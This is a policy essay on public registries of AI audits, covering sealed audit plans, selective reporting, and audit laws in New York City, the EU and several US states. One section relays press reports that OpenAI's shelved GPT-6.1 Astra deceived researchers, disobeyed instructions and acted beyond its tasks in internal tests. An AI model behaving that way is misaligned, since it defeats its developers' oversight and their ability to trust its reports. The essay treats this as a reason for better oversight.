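Suppose a company, or an auditor who wants to please it, seals ten plans that are identical except for the pass mark, which runs from 90% to 99%. The model then scores 94.6%. The company opens the plan with a 94% pass mark and announces that its model passed a test whose terms were fixed a week earlier. The other nine plans stay in the log as hashes that outsiders can't read. The timestamp is genuine and the opened plan matches its hash, but both are worthless as evidence because the company would have had a suitable plan for any score of 90% or more.

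To prevent this, the registry must number every sealed plan and publicly name the audit and system it covers. Every plan also needs an opening deadline, and the registry should list any plan still sealed after that date as overdue. If a company sealed ten plans for one audit, readers would see that there were ten and could ask why. The contract should also name a single registry, because otherwise the company could seal each plan in a different one.

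*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, suggests a further penalty. It sets a total allowance for false passes in advance, and each confirmatory audit uses up part of that allowance when it starts, even if nobody finishes it. Starting extra audits would then make each one harder to pass, just as a company that wants credit for any of ten measures faces a stricter test on each.

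Numbering doesn't help if the company never registers the audit. Reilly discusses this problem for registers of the AI systems an organisation uses, under the heading "Omission and Selective Registration". An audit registry would have the same weakness, because an unregistered item leaves no evidence. Reilly proposes that the operator regularly sign a statement of what the register covers, how the operator looks for missing entries and what gaps it knows about. An omission discovered later would then contradict a signed claim. The statement would not reveal the omission, so Reilly advises readers to compare the register with independent evidence such as payments to suppliers. For audits, the equivalent would be invoices from auditors and records of who had access to the model.

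Reilly's proposal is a sensible design, but it has no official standing. It is an individual Internet-Draft, submitted in August 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can publish such a draft, and Kumari (2025) points out in *Just because it's an Internet-Draft doesn't mean anything... at all* that publication doesn't mean the IETF agrees with it.

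### Leaving the plan with an archive or regulator

An auditor can often do without this cryptography by filing the plan with a trusted archive. Thomas and colleagues used AsPredicted, a website where researchers answer a short list of questions about a planned study and receive a dated record. The Open Science Framework (OSF), another archive, lets researchers keep a registration hidden for a time. The study *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its files there at four points between October 13 and 16, 2026, and they became public with the first version of the paper. The researchers recorded changes between those points in a private repository, so outsiders have firm dates for the four registrations but not for every amendment.

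For most commissioned audits, an archive is enough if it is independent of both the auditor and the auditee, records the date itself, and publishes the plan on a fixed date without needing permission from either. If an archive lets people keep plans private forever, someone can file ten plans and reveal only the one that fits the results, even if the archive holds the complete text of all ten.

A regulator can read the plan and compare it with the results, which no archive or log does. The FDA made this comparison for drug trials, but doctors could not. A plan in a regulator's files is enough for the regulator's own decision, but outsiders also need a right to see the plan, or at least its date and hash.

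Hashes are most useful when nobody else should hold the plan, such as when it contains working cyberattacks, or when readers in different countries don't trust the same archive. The two methods also work well together. Reilly wants both a timestamp and an archived copy, because a timestamp is of little use if the file has disappeared, and a file whose date nobody can verify is even less useful.

Neither method stops people from looking at results too early. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes an example. The researchers deposited their protocol with Software Heritage, an independent archive of computer code, before they generated the random numbers for their experiment. They had planned to look at no results until all 60 runs had finished, but their software evaluated each run as it ended, so they saw outcomes before they corrected an error in one of the registered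 figures and before they reached a verdict. They report that the correction did not change the 60 results. Readers know about the lapse because the researchers disclosed it.

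## What would a public registry of AI audits record?

An audit registry gains an entry as soon as an audit begins. People often confuse it with two other kinds of list. A registry of AI systems lists the tools that companies or public bodies use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A registry of models lists the programs that many of those tools run on, such as GPT-5.

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot built on a commercial model, hires an auditor, and cancels the audit after three days of poor test results. The chatbot's entry in the registry of systems and the model's entry in the registry of models would not change. The audit registry would show when the audit began and that it has no result.

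Readers could also use the registry to calculate how much the missing results might change the pass rate. Suppose 100 audits begin in a year, 60 are published, and 54 of those are passes. Without a registry, readers would see only the 90% pass rate among published audits. If they also knew that 40 results were missing, they could calculate that the pass rate for all 100 audits was between 54% (if all 40 were fails) and 94% (if all 40 were passes). Each result published late would narrow that range.

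### What the proposals would list

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing. Of these, 82% wanted compulsory disclosure of audit results (42% favoured releasing the full code, methods and outcomes, and 39% only the key metrics). The 82% covers all respondents, including 96 who had never taken part in an audit, although the paper sometimes attributes it to auditors. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more.

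Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, told the researchers that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. This is a good reason to make a registry compulsory. If registration is voluntary, auditors who insist on it will lose work to those who don't. Costanza-Chock and colleagues want a legal duty to disclose key results and methods. They leave open whether the results should be public, like restaurant inspections, or be kept in a database that vetted people can consult on request, like the airline industry's safety audits.

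Raji also worked on *Outsider Oversight*, which proposes the database of audit reports described earlier but does not choose between legislation and self-regulation. It cites EDGAR, the US database of company filings, as a precedent, since anyone can use it to look up who audited a company's accounts and read the audit report. The paper also notes that the body overseeing US financial auditors agrees not to publish certain defects in a firm's work if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI would reward repairs, but it would also hide failed first attempts.

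*Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommends a national registry of high-risk AI deployments and, separately, a national registry of "disclosable" audits. Limiting the second registry to "disclosable" audits could defeat its purpose. If a confidentiality clause were enough to make an audit non-disclosable, a company could keep any audit out of the registry by putting such a clause in the contract.

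*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) proposes a registry of AI systems, run by a new regulatory office, that would also hold audit results. Developers would publish the results of their own standardised tests on an "AI card", and could earn certificates through automated audits in which the office's server queries the system. The office would conduct full external audits rarely, either at random or on evidence of wrongdoing, and would publish only summaries. The automated audits are voluntary, so a developer that fails one might try again until it earns the certificate. The office could keep this from misleading anyone by publishing every attempt, since each would pass through its server.

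The "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" that Hill proposes in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* is closer to product licensing than to a registry of tests, despite its name. It would require organisations to register new AI products and major updates and to assess their psychological, ethical and social effects before release. High-risk systems would have to meet set thresholds before deployment.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a live "assurance tracker", a public website run by an oversight body. It would show each company's stated policies, applicable regulations, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. A reader might notice that a company had changed its auditor, but might not learn that the first auditor had started work and never reported.

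In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a registry of models rather than audits. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government before public deployment. Each entry would cover details such as the model's size and security, the computing power and data used to train it, and the results of any evaluations the developer had run. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and those that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover. The registry is meant to inform governments, and much of its content would be confidential. It would help a regulator find out who built a model but would do little to help the public find a shelved audit.

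| Proposal | Main contents | Who would run it | Compulsory? | What prompts an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Key audit results and methods | Left open | Yes | A finished audit |
| *Outsider Oversight* | Summaries of audit reports | Left open | Left open | A finished audit |
| NTIA | "Disclosable" audits | Federal government, no agency named | Left open | Left open |
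| Grabowicz and colleagues | AI systems, with test results and certificates | New regulatory office | Yes, for riskier systems | Putting a system on the market |
| Hill | New products and updates, with impact assessments | Left open | Yes | A planned release |
| Brundage and colleagues | Policies, regulations, lead auditors, conclusions | Oversight body | Left open | A material change |
| McKernon and colleagues | Advanced models | National government | Yes, with fines | A planned public release |

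None of these seven proposals clearly calls for an entry when an audit begins. The closest is a brief suggestion by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay otherwise sceptical of AI registries. Borrowing from clinical trials, they suggest that regulators could make developers register the tests they run before deployment and report the test data, measures and procedures. They do not say when the entry would be due.

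### A model entry

The table adapts the entry for a drug trial to an AI audit.

| Field | What it records | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A permanent number and the date of registration | Before testing |
| Auditee | The company or public body under examination | Before testing |
| Auditor | The lead auditor, who answers for the whole audit | Before testing |
| Payer | Who pays, who chose the auditor, and other financial ties between them | Before testing |
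| System version | The exact version, or a code number if it is unreleased | Before testing; the public name on release |
| Earlier audits | The numbers of all registered audits of this system and its previous versions | Before testing |
| Question | The claim under test, or a broad category if the claim is sensitive | Before testing |
| Audit plan | The plan, or its hash and opening date if it is sealed | Before testing |
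| Dates | First day of testing, and last day for publishing the result | Before testing |
| Status | Registered, testing, stopped, overdue or complete | Within a week of any change |
| Reason for stopping | One statement from the auditor and one from the auditee | Within a week of stopping |
| Result | Every planned measure beside its pass mark, and any departures from the plan | By the due date |
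| Report | The report, or the version of it that is public | By the due date |
| Conditions | The version, safety settings and uses to which the result applies | With the result, then after any important change |

Clinical trial registries list each trial's funder and sponsor. An audit entry has to list the payer and the auditor separately and record who chose whom, because current evaluation reports contain almost no information about this. It also has to include the pass mark, which has no equivalent in the World Health Organization's list for trials.

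The list of earlier audits shows readers whether an audit is the first attempt or the fifth. An auditor hired for the fifth attempt might not know about the other four, so the registry should compile the list itself, using the auditee's name and the system's code number. A company could still present an old system as a new one, but it would have to make a false statement to do so.

When an audit stops, the registry should record separate explanations from the company and the auditor, because they may disagree about the reason. The company might write that it had replaced the model, while the auditor writes that the company cut off access after the first results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and want the company's objections recorded where appropriate. Each party should also pick a reason from a short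 fixed list, such as "access withdrawn" or "system discontinued", so that researchers can count how often each reason is given.

The due date should be much earlier than the one-year limit for American drug trials, because the developer may replace the model within a year. Sixty days after the last test would be a reasonable starting point. The website should mark late entries as overdue automatically, without waiting for an official to investigate.

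### What should trigger an entry

A good rule would be that the auditee may not give an auditor access for testing until the audit has a registry number. Both parties can easily check this, and neither knows the result yet. A planned release would be too late to trigger registration, because the tests may already be over. Signing a contract happens earlier and leaves a paper trail, but one contract can cover several years of audits.

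The rule also needs a definition of an audit. Respondents to Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey split almost evenly on whether regulation should define audits explicitly (47%) or only provide standards (53%). Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract disingenuous firms, while O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be too narrow. A registry can use a broad definition because registering an audit doesn't involve judging its methods. Any test that an outsider runs on a system under an agreement with the company responsible for it should count, whether the parties call it an audit, an assessment or consulting in their contract.

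Researchers who test a public chatbot without any such agreement should be exempt, because the company can't shelve their results. Guha and colleagues also warn that burdens on independent and open-source researchers could slow public understanding of AI, much of which comes from their work.

Automated monitoring doesn't fit the pattern of one entry per audit. Brundage and colleagues envisage yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks of the features that change fastest. Each review could have its own entry. The automated checks might run thousands of times a day, so they should share one entry, with results due at fixed intervals, such as every three months.

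It is harder to decide whether a registry should include a company's internal tests. Developers test unfinished models constantly, so requiring them to register every test would make the important ones hard to find. But if no internal test counts, a company can rehearse an audit privately and hire an outsider only once it is sure of passing. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that companies rarely publish internal audits. In one exception, it emerged in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

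A reasonable compromise would require companies to register internal tests before running them if they plan to cite the results in public or use them to decide whether to release a system. A company could still run a test in secret before registering it, so an entry for an internal test would be weaker evidence than one for an outside audit, and the registry should clearly label it as internal.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and other unreleased models

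According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed press reports that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted outside its assigned tasks.

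A registry triggered by public release would have no entry for this model. A registry limited to outside auditors would have one only if an outside auditor had also tested it. Under the compromise above, OpenAI would have registered its release tests before running them, and the public would have learned of the model's failure without relying on the company or a newspaper to report it.

Audits of models that are never sold are still worth recording. A company can use such a model internally, and Brundage and colleagues note that harm can arise even if a model never reaches outside users. A failed audit is also relevant to the company's next model, which may be the same one with adjustments and a new name.

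The case for a full public account is weaker. OpenAI found a problem and held the model back, which is what safety tests are for, and publishing a detailed record of every such decision could make companies reluctant to run the tests. For a model that stays unreleased, the registry entry could give the dates, the broad type of test, the fact that the model failed, and whether the company still uses it internally. If the company later releases the model or a close descendant, it should have to publish the full result.

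Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models secret, since rivals would learn what is coming from an entry for "GPT-7, version 3". Using a code number in the entry solves most of this problem. The registry would keep the model's name private and publish it on release, or after a fixed period, such as a year, if the model never came out. If the name were never published, the entry would be no more useful than the "investigational drug" entries that the journal editors rejected.

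### Questions too sensitive to publish

Brundage and colleagues want the public to know who performs an assessment, when, why and how, but they write in a footnote that it would often be inappropriate to publish details such as an audit's scope. If an audit tests whether a model helps people make a particular toxin, for example, its title alone could direct attackers to a weakness that the developer has yet to fix.

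Leaving such audits out of the registry would itself reveal information. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a blog post about a voluntary registry for researchers, points out that if dangerous work is missing from an otherwise full list, a novice can find it by looking for the gaps. Registering a study and then not publishing it also reveals something. The post concludes that the idea's drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits, partly because writing up failed experiments takes time and many researchers would have to cooperate. That conclusion applies less to commissioned audits, where the auditor writes a report anyway and a law or contract can require registration.

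The argument about gaps does apply to audits, and it suggests that sensitive entries should look as ordinary as possible. If only the most dangerous audits had vague entries, the vagueness would reveal which audits they were. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks that auditors should examine into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction. The entry for every audit of an advanced model could list one of these categories, with the precise question kept in a sealed plan. An audit about toxins would then look the same as one about email scams.

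The auditor's name can also reveal what the audit covers, for example if the firm tests only for biological risks. The registry could name the lead auditor at once and the specialist subcontractors when it publishes the result. Naming nobody would be a mistake, because readers could not judge whether the auditor was independent.

If the public entry names only a broad category, such as "misuse", a company could get a bad result on cyberattacks and report only a good result on fraud. For the most dangerous topics, where the public may never see the sealed plan, a regulator or another trusted reader should compare the plan with the full report and state publicly whether they match.

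### How governments have filled registries of AI systems

Several governments already have schemes for listing AI systems. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. The EU's AI Act establishes a database for high-risk systems. According to Grabowicz and colleagues, a provider must deposit its conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) before putting the system on the EU market. Nobody had yet drawn up the database's functional specifications when they revised their paper in 2025.

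These lists have a different purpose from an audit registry. A British record can show that a council uses an algorithm to prioritise housing repairs, but the council could abandon an audit of that algorithm without changing the record. In the EU, a provider could fail an assessment, repair the system and submit only the assessment it passed. That assessment may be enough to decide whether the repaired system can go on sale, but readers would not learn how many attempts it took.

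An incomplete list can be worse than none if readers take a missing entry to mean that a system doesn't exist. In the United States, a presidential order requires federal agencies to publish inventories of the ways they use AI, but Guha and colleagues report that Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system it used heavily. Large agencies found it easier to comply than small ones, and the vague definition of AI may have contributed to the uneven results.

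A registry of audits would work best alongside a good registry of systems. The audit registry can show when a registered audit's result is missing, but not when a system was never audited. If each system's entry linked to its audits, readers could see both problems. This would matter most where the law requires an audit, because an empty list would suggest a breach.

### Does a registry fit the problem?

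Guha and colleagues argue that registration often doesn't fit the harm it is supposed to prevent. Their main example is the proposal to register large language models to stop terrorists from making biological weapons. Much of the relevant information is already available through search engines and public libraries, neither of which requires registration, so a government might do better to control the materials needed to make the weapons.

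This objection is much stronger against a registry of models than against a registry of audits. Listing audits directly addresses the problem of misleading evidence. It would not by itself make a chatbot safer, and it would do nothing about a company that never commissions an audit or one that registers an easy test and passes it.

Their practical objections apply more evenly. One is volume, since the website Hugging Face alone held more than 120,000 models when they wrote, and even a small share of those could overwhelm a regulator. There should be far fewer commissioned audits, because each needs an outside party and an agreement, but cheap automated audits could raise the number. Another objection is that companies could evade the rules. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. A company could similarly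 replace an audit with informal advice and ask its adviser to write nothing down.

A regulator must also check that the entries are true and complete, and medicine's record on this is poor. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of trials had broken the federal reporting rules. But they also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after the government required them to register.

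They conclude that registration does the most good when it informs a government decision. Public purchasing is an obvious candidate, and Brundage and colleagues already want governments to require audits of the advanced AI they buy. Governments could also consider only audits registered before testing began. Developers hoping to sell to them would then have to register audits before knowing the results, as drug companies do with trials under the journals' rule.

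## What happened where the law already requires AI audits to be published?

New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms to publish audits of how well they follow its rules. Researchers found few audits in New York, and nearly all of those were favourable. In Europe, almost every company that owed an audit published one, and most of the audits included unfavourable findings. Much of the difference is probably due to New York employers deciding for themselves whether the law covers them, whereas the European Commission publishes a list of the companies that must comply.

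### What New York employers must post

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

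The definition of a covered tool, quoted by CIO Dive, starts broadly with "any computational process" derived from techniques such as machine learning. The city's rules narrow it to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. A company whose recruiters read a score alongside a CV can therefore decide that its tool isn't covered, and it doesn't have to report that decision. The city keeps no central list of audits, so anyone looking for an audit has to search the employer's website.

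Employers that do post an audit can still influence the result. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law lets them leave out some of their historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each half of the year. It selects 200 men in each half, but 120 women in the first half and 180 in the second. The impact ratio for women is 0.75 for the whole year and 0.90 for the second half alone. An employer could post the 0.90 with the dates beside it, and few job applicants would realise from the dates that the employer had left out the first half of the year.

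The law also requires a summary of only the most recent audit. An employer that gets a poor result can hire a second auditor before it starts using the tool and post only the second result, which is the five-audit problem on a smaller scale.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers and record what a job applicant would find. The students found 18 audits and only 13 of the required notices telling applicants that an employer uses a covered tool.

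An employer with no posted audit may have decided that its tool wasn't covered, stopped using such a tool, or never used one. The researchers therefore call a missing audit "null compliance" rather than a breach.

Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could be because employers with worse results didn't publish them, or because the employers that post audits are the ones that buy better tools. The data may also be unreliable. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits conducted under the law and listed data reliability among the law's problems. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that has built software to help employers comply.

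### The Comptroller checks the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department mishandled complaints and made mistakes when checking compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little to find breaches on its own initiative.

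RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The gap suggests that the department missed a good deal. But no one can call the 17 violations until the same uncertainty about who is covered is settled.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and in April 2026 RiskTemplate predicted tougher enforcement that year. More inspections would help, since a regulator, unlike a student, can ask an employer how it uses a tool. But the public still wouldn't be able to interpret a missing audit. Because a false statement is much easier to punish than silence, a simple remedy would be to make every large employer state publicly whether it uses a covered tool and, if it considers one of its tools exempt, why.

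### How Europe audits the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and publishes a list of them, which includes Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. A published audit of ChatGPT is unlikely before late 2027, because the duties begin four months after designation and the first audit can take another year.

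Platforms had long published figures about their own conduct, but doubts about the reliability of those figures led to calls for outside verification (Zornetta, *Beyond Self-Reporting*, 2026). Article 37 of the Act therefore requires each listed service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The service pays for the audit, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes, and the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. The audit report must also describe what the auditor examined, the method, the main findings and any third parties consulted, according to the text of Article 37 quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). If an opinion is not "positive", the auditor recommends improvements, and the service must publish a reply.

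Article 42 requires the company to send the report to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay, then publish it within three months of receiving it. The company may remove passages from the public version if they contain confidential information, would weaken the service's security or public security, or could harm users. The regulators still get the complete report, along with the company's reasons for each removal.

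### Bad news in almost every report

| Round | Reports | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 19 | 18 contained negative conclusions; Wikipedia's did not |
| Late 2025 | 23 | 19 negative, one positive with comments (Snapchat), one fully positive (Stripchat) |
| Late 2026 | Incomplete on December 1 | No full count yet |

The figures for the first two rounds come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which gives the overall opinion for 21 of the 23 reports in the second round. Two more companies, the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published their reports when the others did.

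These results show that the law can make a company publish an unfavourable audit of itself. They are weaker evidence of how badly the platforms behaved, because each audit checks dozens of obligations. A platform with a 95% chance of satisfying each of 50 independent obligations would still have about a 92% chance of failing at least one. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that the rules on content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round. KPMG audits TikTok, so it competes in the market it describes.

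The Commission's list of services showed who owed a report, which is part of what an audit registry would do, so outsiders could see that Temu and XNXX were missing. The reports are scattered across company websites, and outsiders have had to collect them. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* points readers to a list kept by the company Tremau, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library that their publication, Tech Policy Press, built for the purpose. The reports are still difficult to compare. When the DSA Observatory examined how eight platforms let influencers label paid posts, it found that the auditors documented compliance in widely different ways.

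### Redactions and missing opinions

Some companies have removed passages, as the law allows. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists a report on Pinterest whose file name ends "with-Redactions". *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) studied audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok using the non-confidential versions. Nobody appears to have measured how much the companies removed or which of the permitted reasons they gave. Regulators have both the full and published versions, so they could publish this information without revealing any of the removed text.

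The more serious omissions were in the audits themselves. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 of the provisions that apply to Facebook, and that KPMG skipped six for TikTok. These included what are probably the most important duties in the Act, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. The auditors explained that the Commission was already investigating the platforms on these points and might have evidence they hadn't seen.

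This was the policy of an industry group, the European Contact Group, whose members include EY, KPMG and Deloitte. Those three firms conducted 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in Article 37, and notes that EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors' reason is weak, because an auditor can always report what its own evidence supports and add that the regulator may know more. The policy also removes the outside opinion where there is already reason to suspect a breach.

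The consulting firm FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, while the Commission was investigating how the company handled systemic risks, and still concluded that X had broken some of the rules under investigation. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm affected those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's related recommendations, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with them. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the points under investigation.

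Albert reads this as a company replacing an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. That is plausible, but X's motives aren't public, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Critical auditors sometimes keep their clients. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to check the age of all its visitors.

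Because the law required publication, X could replace FTI but could not withdraw FTI's report. Anyone can still read the negative findings from 2024 and see that conclusions are missing from the 2025 report. If X had commissioned the first audit voluntarily, it could have kept that report private, and the public would have seen only the second.

### Audits against the company's own standards

The Act often uses vague terms, such as "without undue delay", and somebody has to decide what they mean before an auditor can test for compliance. Holznagel found that EY usually copied the law's wording as its criterion and added Facebook's definition if there was one. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out EY interpreting the law.

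Facebook defined handling a user's complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user's content in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel considers the second standard surprisingly lenient. The company therefore chooses the standards that the auditor checks it against. Publication at least lets critics see those standards and argue that seven violations is too many.

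A similar problem arose with the duty to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Campaign groups complained that the option on Facebook and Instagram did not stay on once a user had chosen it, but EY did not mention this as a problem. Holznagel thinks EY overlooked the issue because it had never worked out what the duty required, and perhaps because it hadn't tried the option as a user would. The audit reports describe tests so generally that readers can't tell how many accounts, devices or settings an auditor tried.

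The audits are also least informative about AI. In its report on YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and the auditors of TikTok and LinkedIn made similar statements. EY checked, for instance, that the main factors in YouTube's recommendation system matched their public description. This is useful, but readers can't learn from it whether the system steers teenagers towards harmful videos.

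The Act has largely stopped companies from withholding whole audits, and it prevents them from publishing only a flattering summary. It does much less to prevent lenient pass marks or audits that leave out the hardest questions. The auditor describes its method in the final report, after testing is over, so readers can't check whether the method changed during testing. A company could also pay for a private practice audit before the official one.

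### Fines without a clear link to the audits

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules. It began investigating those breaches in 2023, before the first audit reports existed. Scott and Jahangir also mention a €550 million fine against AliExpress over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Albert explains that the Commission bases these decisions on its own legal findings, although an audit can contribute to the background. It is therefore hard to credit the audits with either fine.

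Missing or incomplete audits seem to have had few consequences so far. When Albert wrote, the European Commission had not formally addressed the auditors' practice of withholding conclusions. The Commission's case against Temu, described in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, concerned illegal products on the platform rather than Temu's audits.

### Disclosure rules for the most advanced models

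Three American states and the EU have adopted rules for developers of the most advanced AI models, but only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. Most of the duties in the state laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Yearly outside audit? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
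| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | The developer's safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | A safety framework and reports on new models |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; Commission enforcement of the underlying law was due from August 2, 2026 | No | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to reduce risks |
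| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes | A framework, model reports, and a redacted audit report with a summary |

California's law requires developers to state how much outside evaluators contributed to their risk assessments. A developer could comply with a sentence naming one evaluator, and would not have to publish that evaluator's report. If it hired three evaluators and disliked two of the results, its published summary might mislead readers about what the three found.

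New York's law has the same weakness. The state opened its registration website in November 2026. The Attorney General has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The register lists developers rather than audits. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

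The EU code gives the regulator much more information than it gives the public. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk, including any external evaluations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks, and models "similarly safe or safer" than existing ones can be exempt. The AI Office can therefore compare a developer's public claims with the full report, as the FDA could with drug trials, while everyone else sees only what the developer publishes.

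The code contains something close to a registered pass mark. Before releasing a model, a developer must have a framework that defines measurable levels of risk and states which are acceptable. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and record the reason and date for any later change. These rules make it harder to redefine acceptable risk after a bad result without the AI Office noticing. But they don't fix the tests, the number of attempts or the analysis in advance, and the developer may have tested the model before finishing the framework.

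*Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from AEI, a Washington think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing technical tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to disclose how many outside evaluations they commissioned, since that requirement would not have to change as models improved.

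### The Illinois audits

From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

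Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor must report its method, its conflicts of interest and any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish it risks a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

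Illinois regulators will know less than European ones. The developer sends them the redacted report, and if they ask for more, the Act gives them access only "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected that regulators might sometimes obtain one. But without a right to the full report, regulators can't easily tell whether a company redacted something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

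The audit also checks whether the developer complied with the Act and followed its own safety framework, but it does not have to include any model testing. As with Facebook's definitions, the company writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. A developer that commits to little in its framework and does all of it could therefore publish a better report than one that commits to more and falls short several times.

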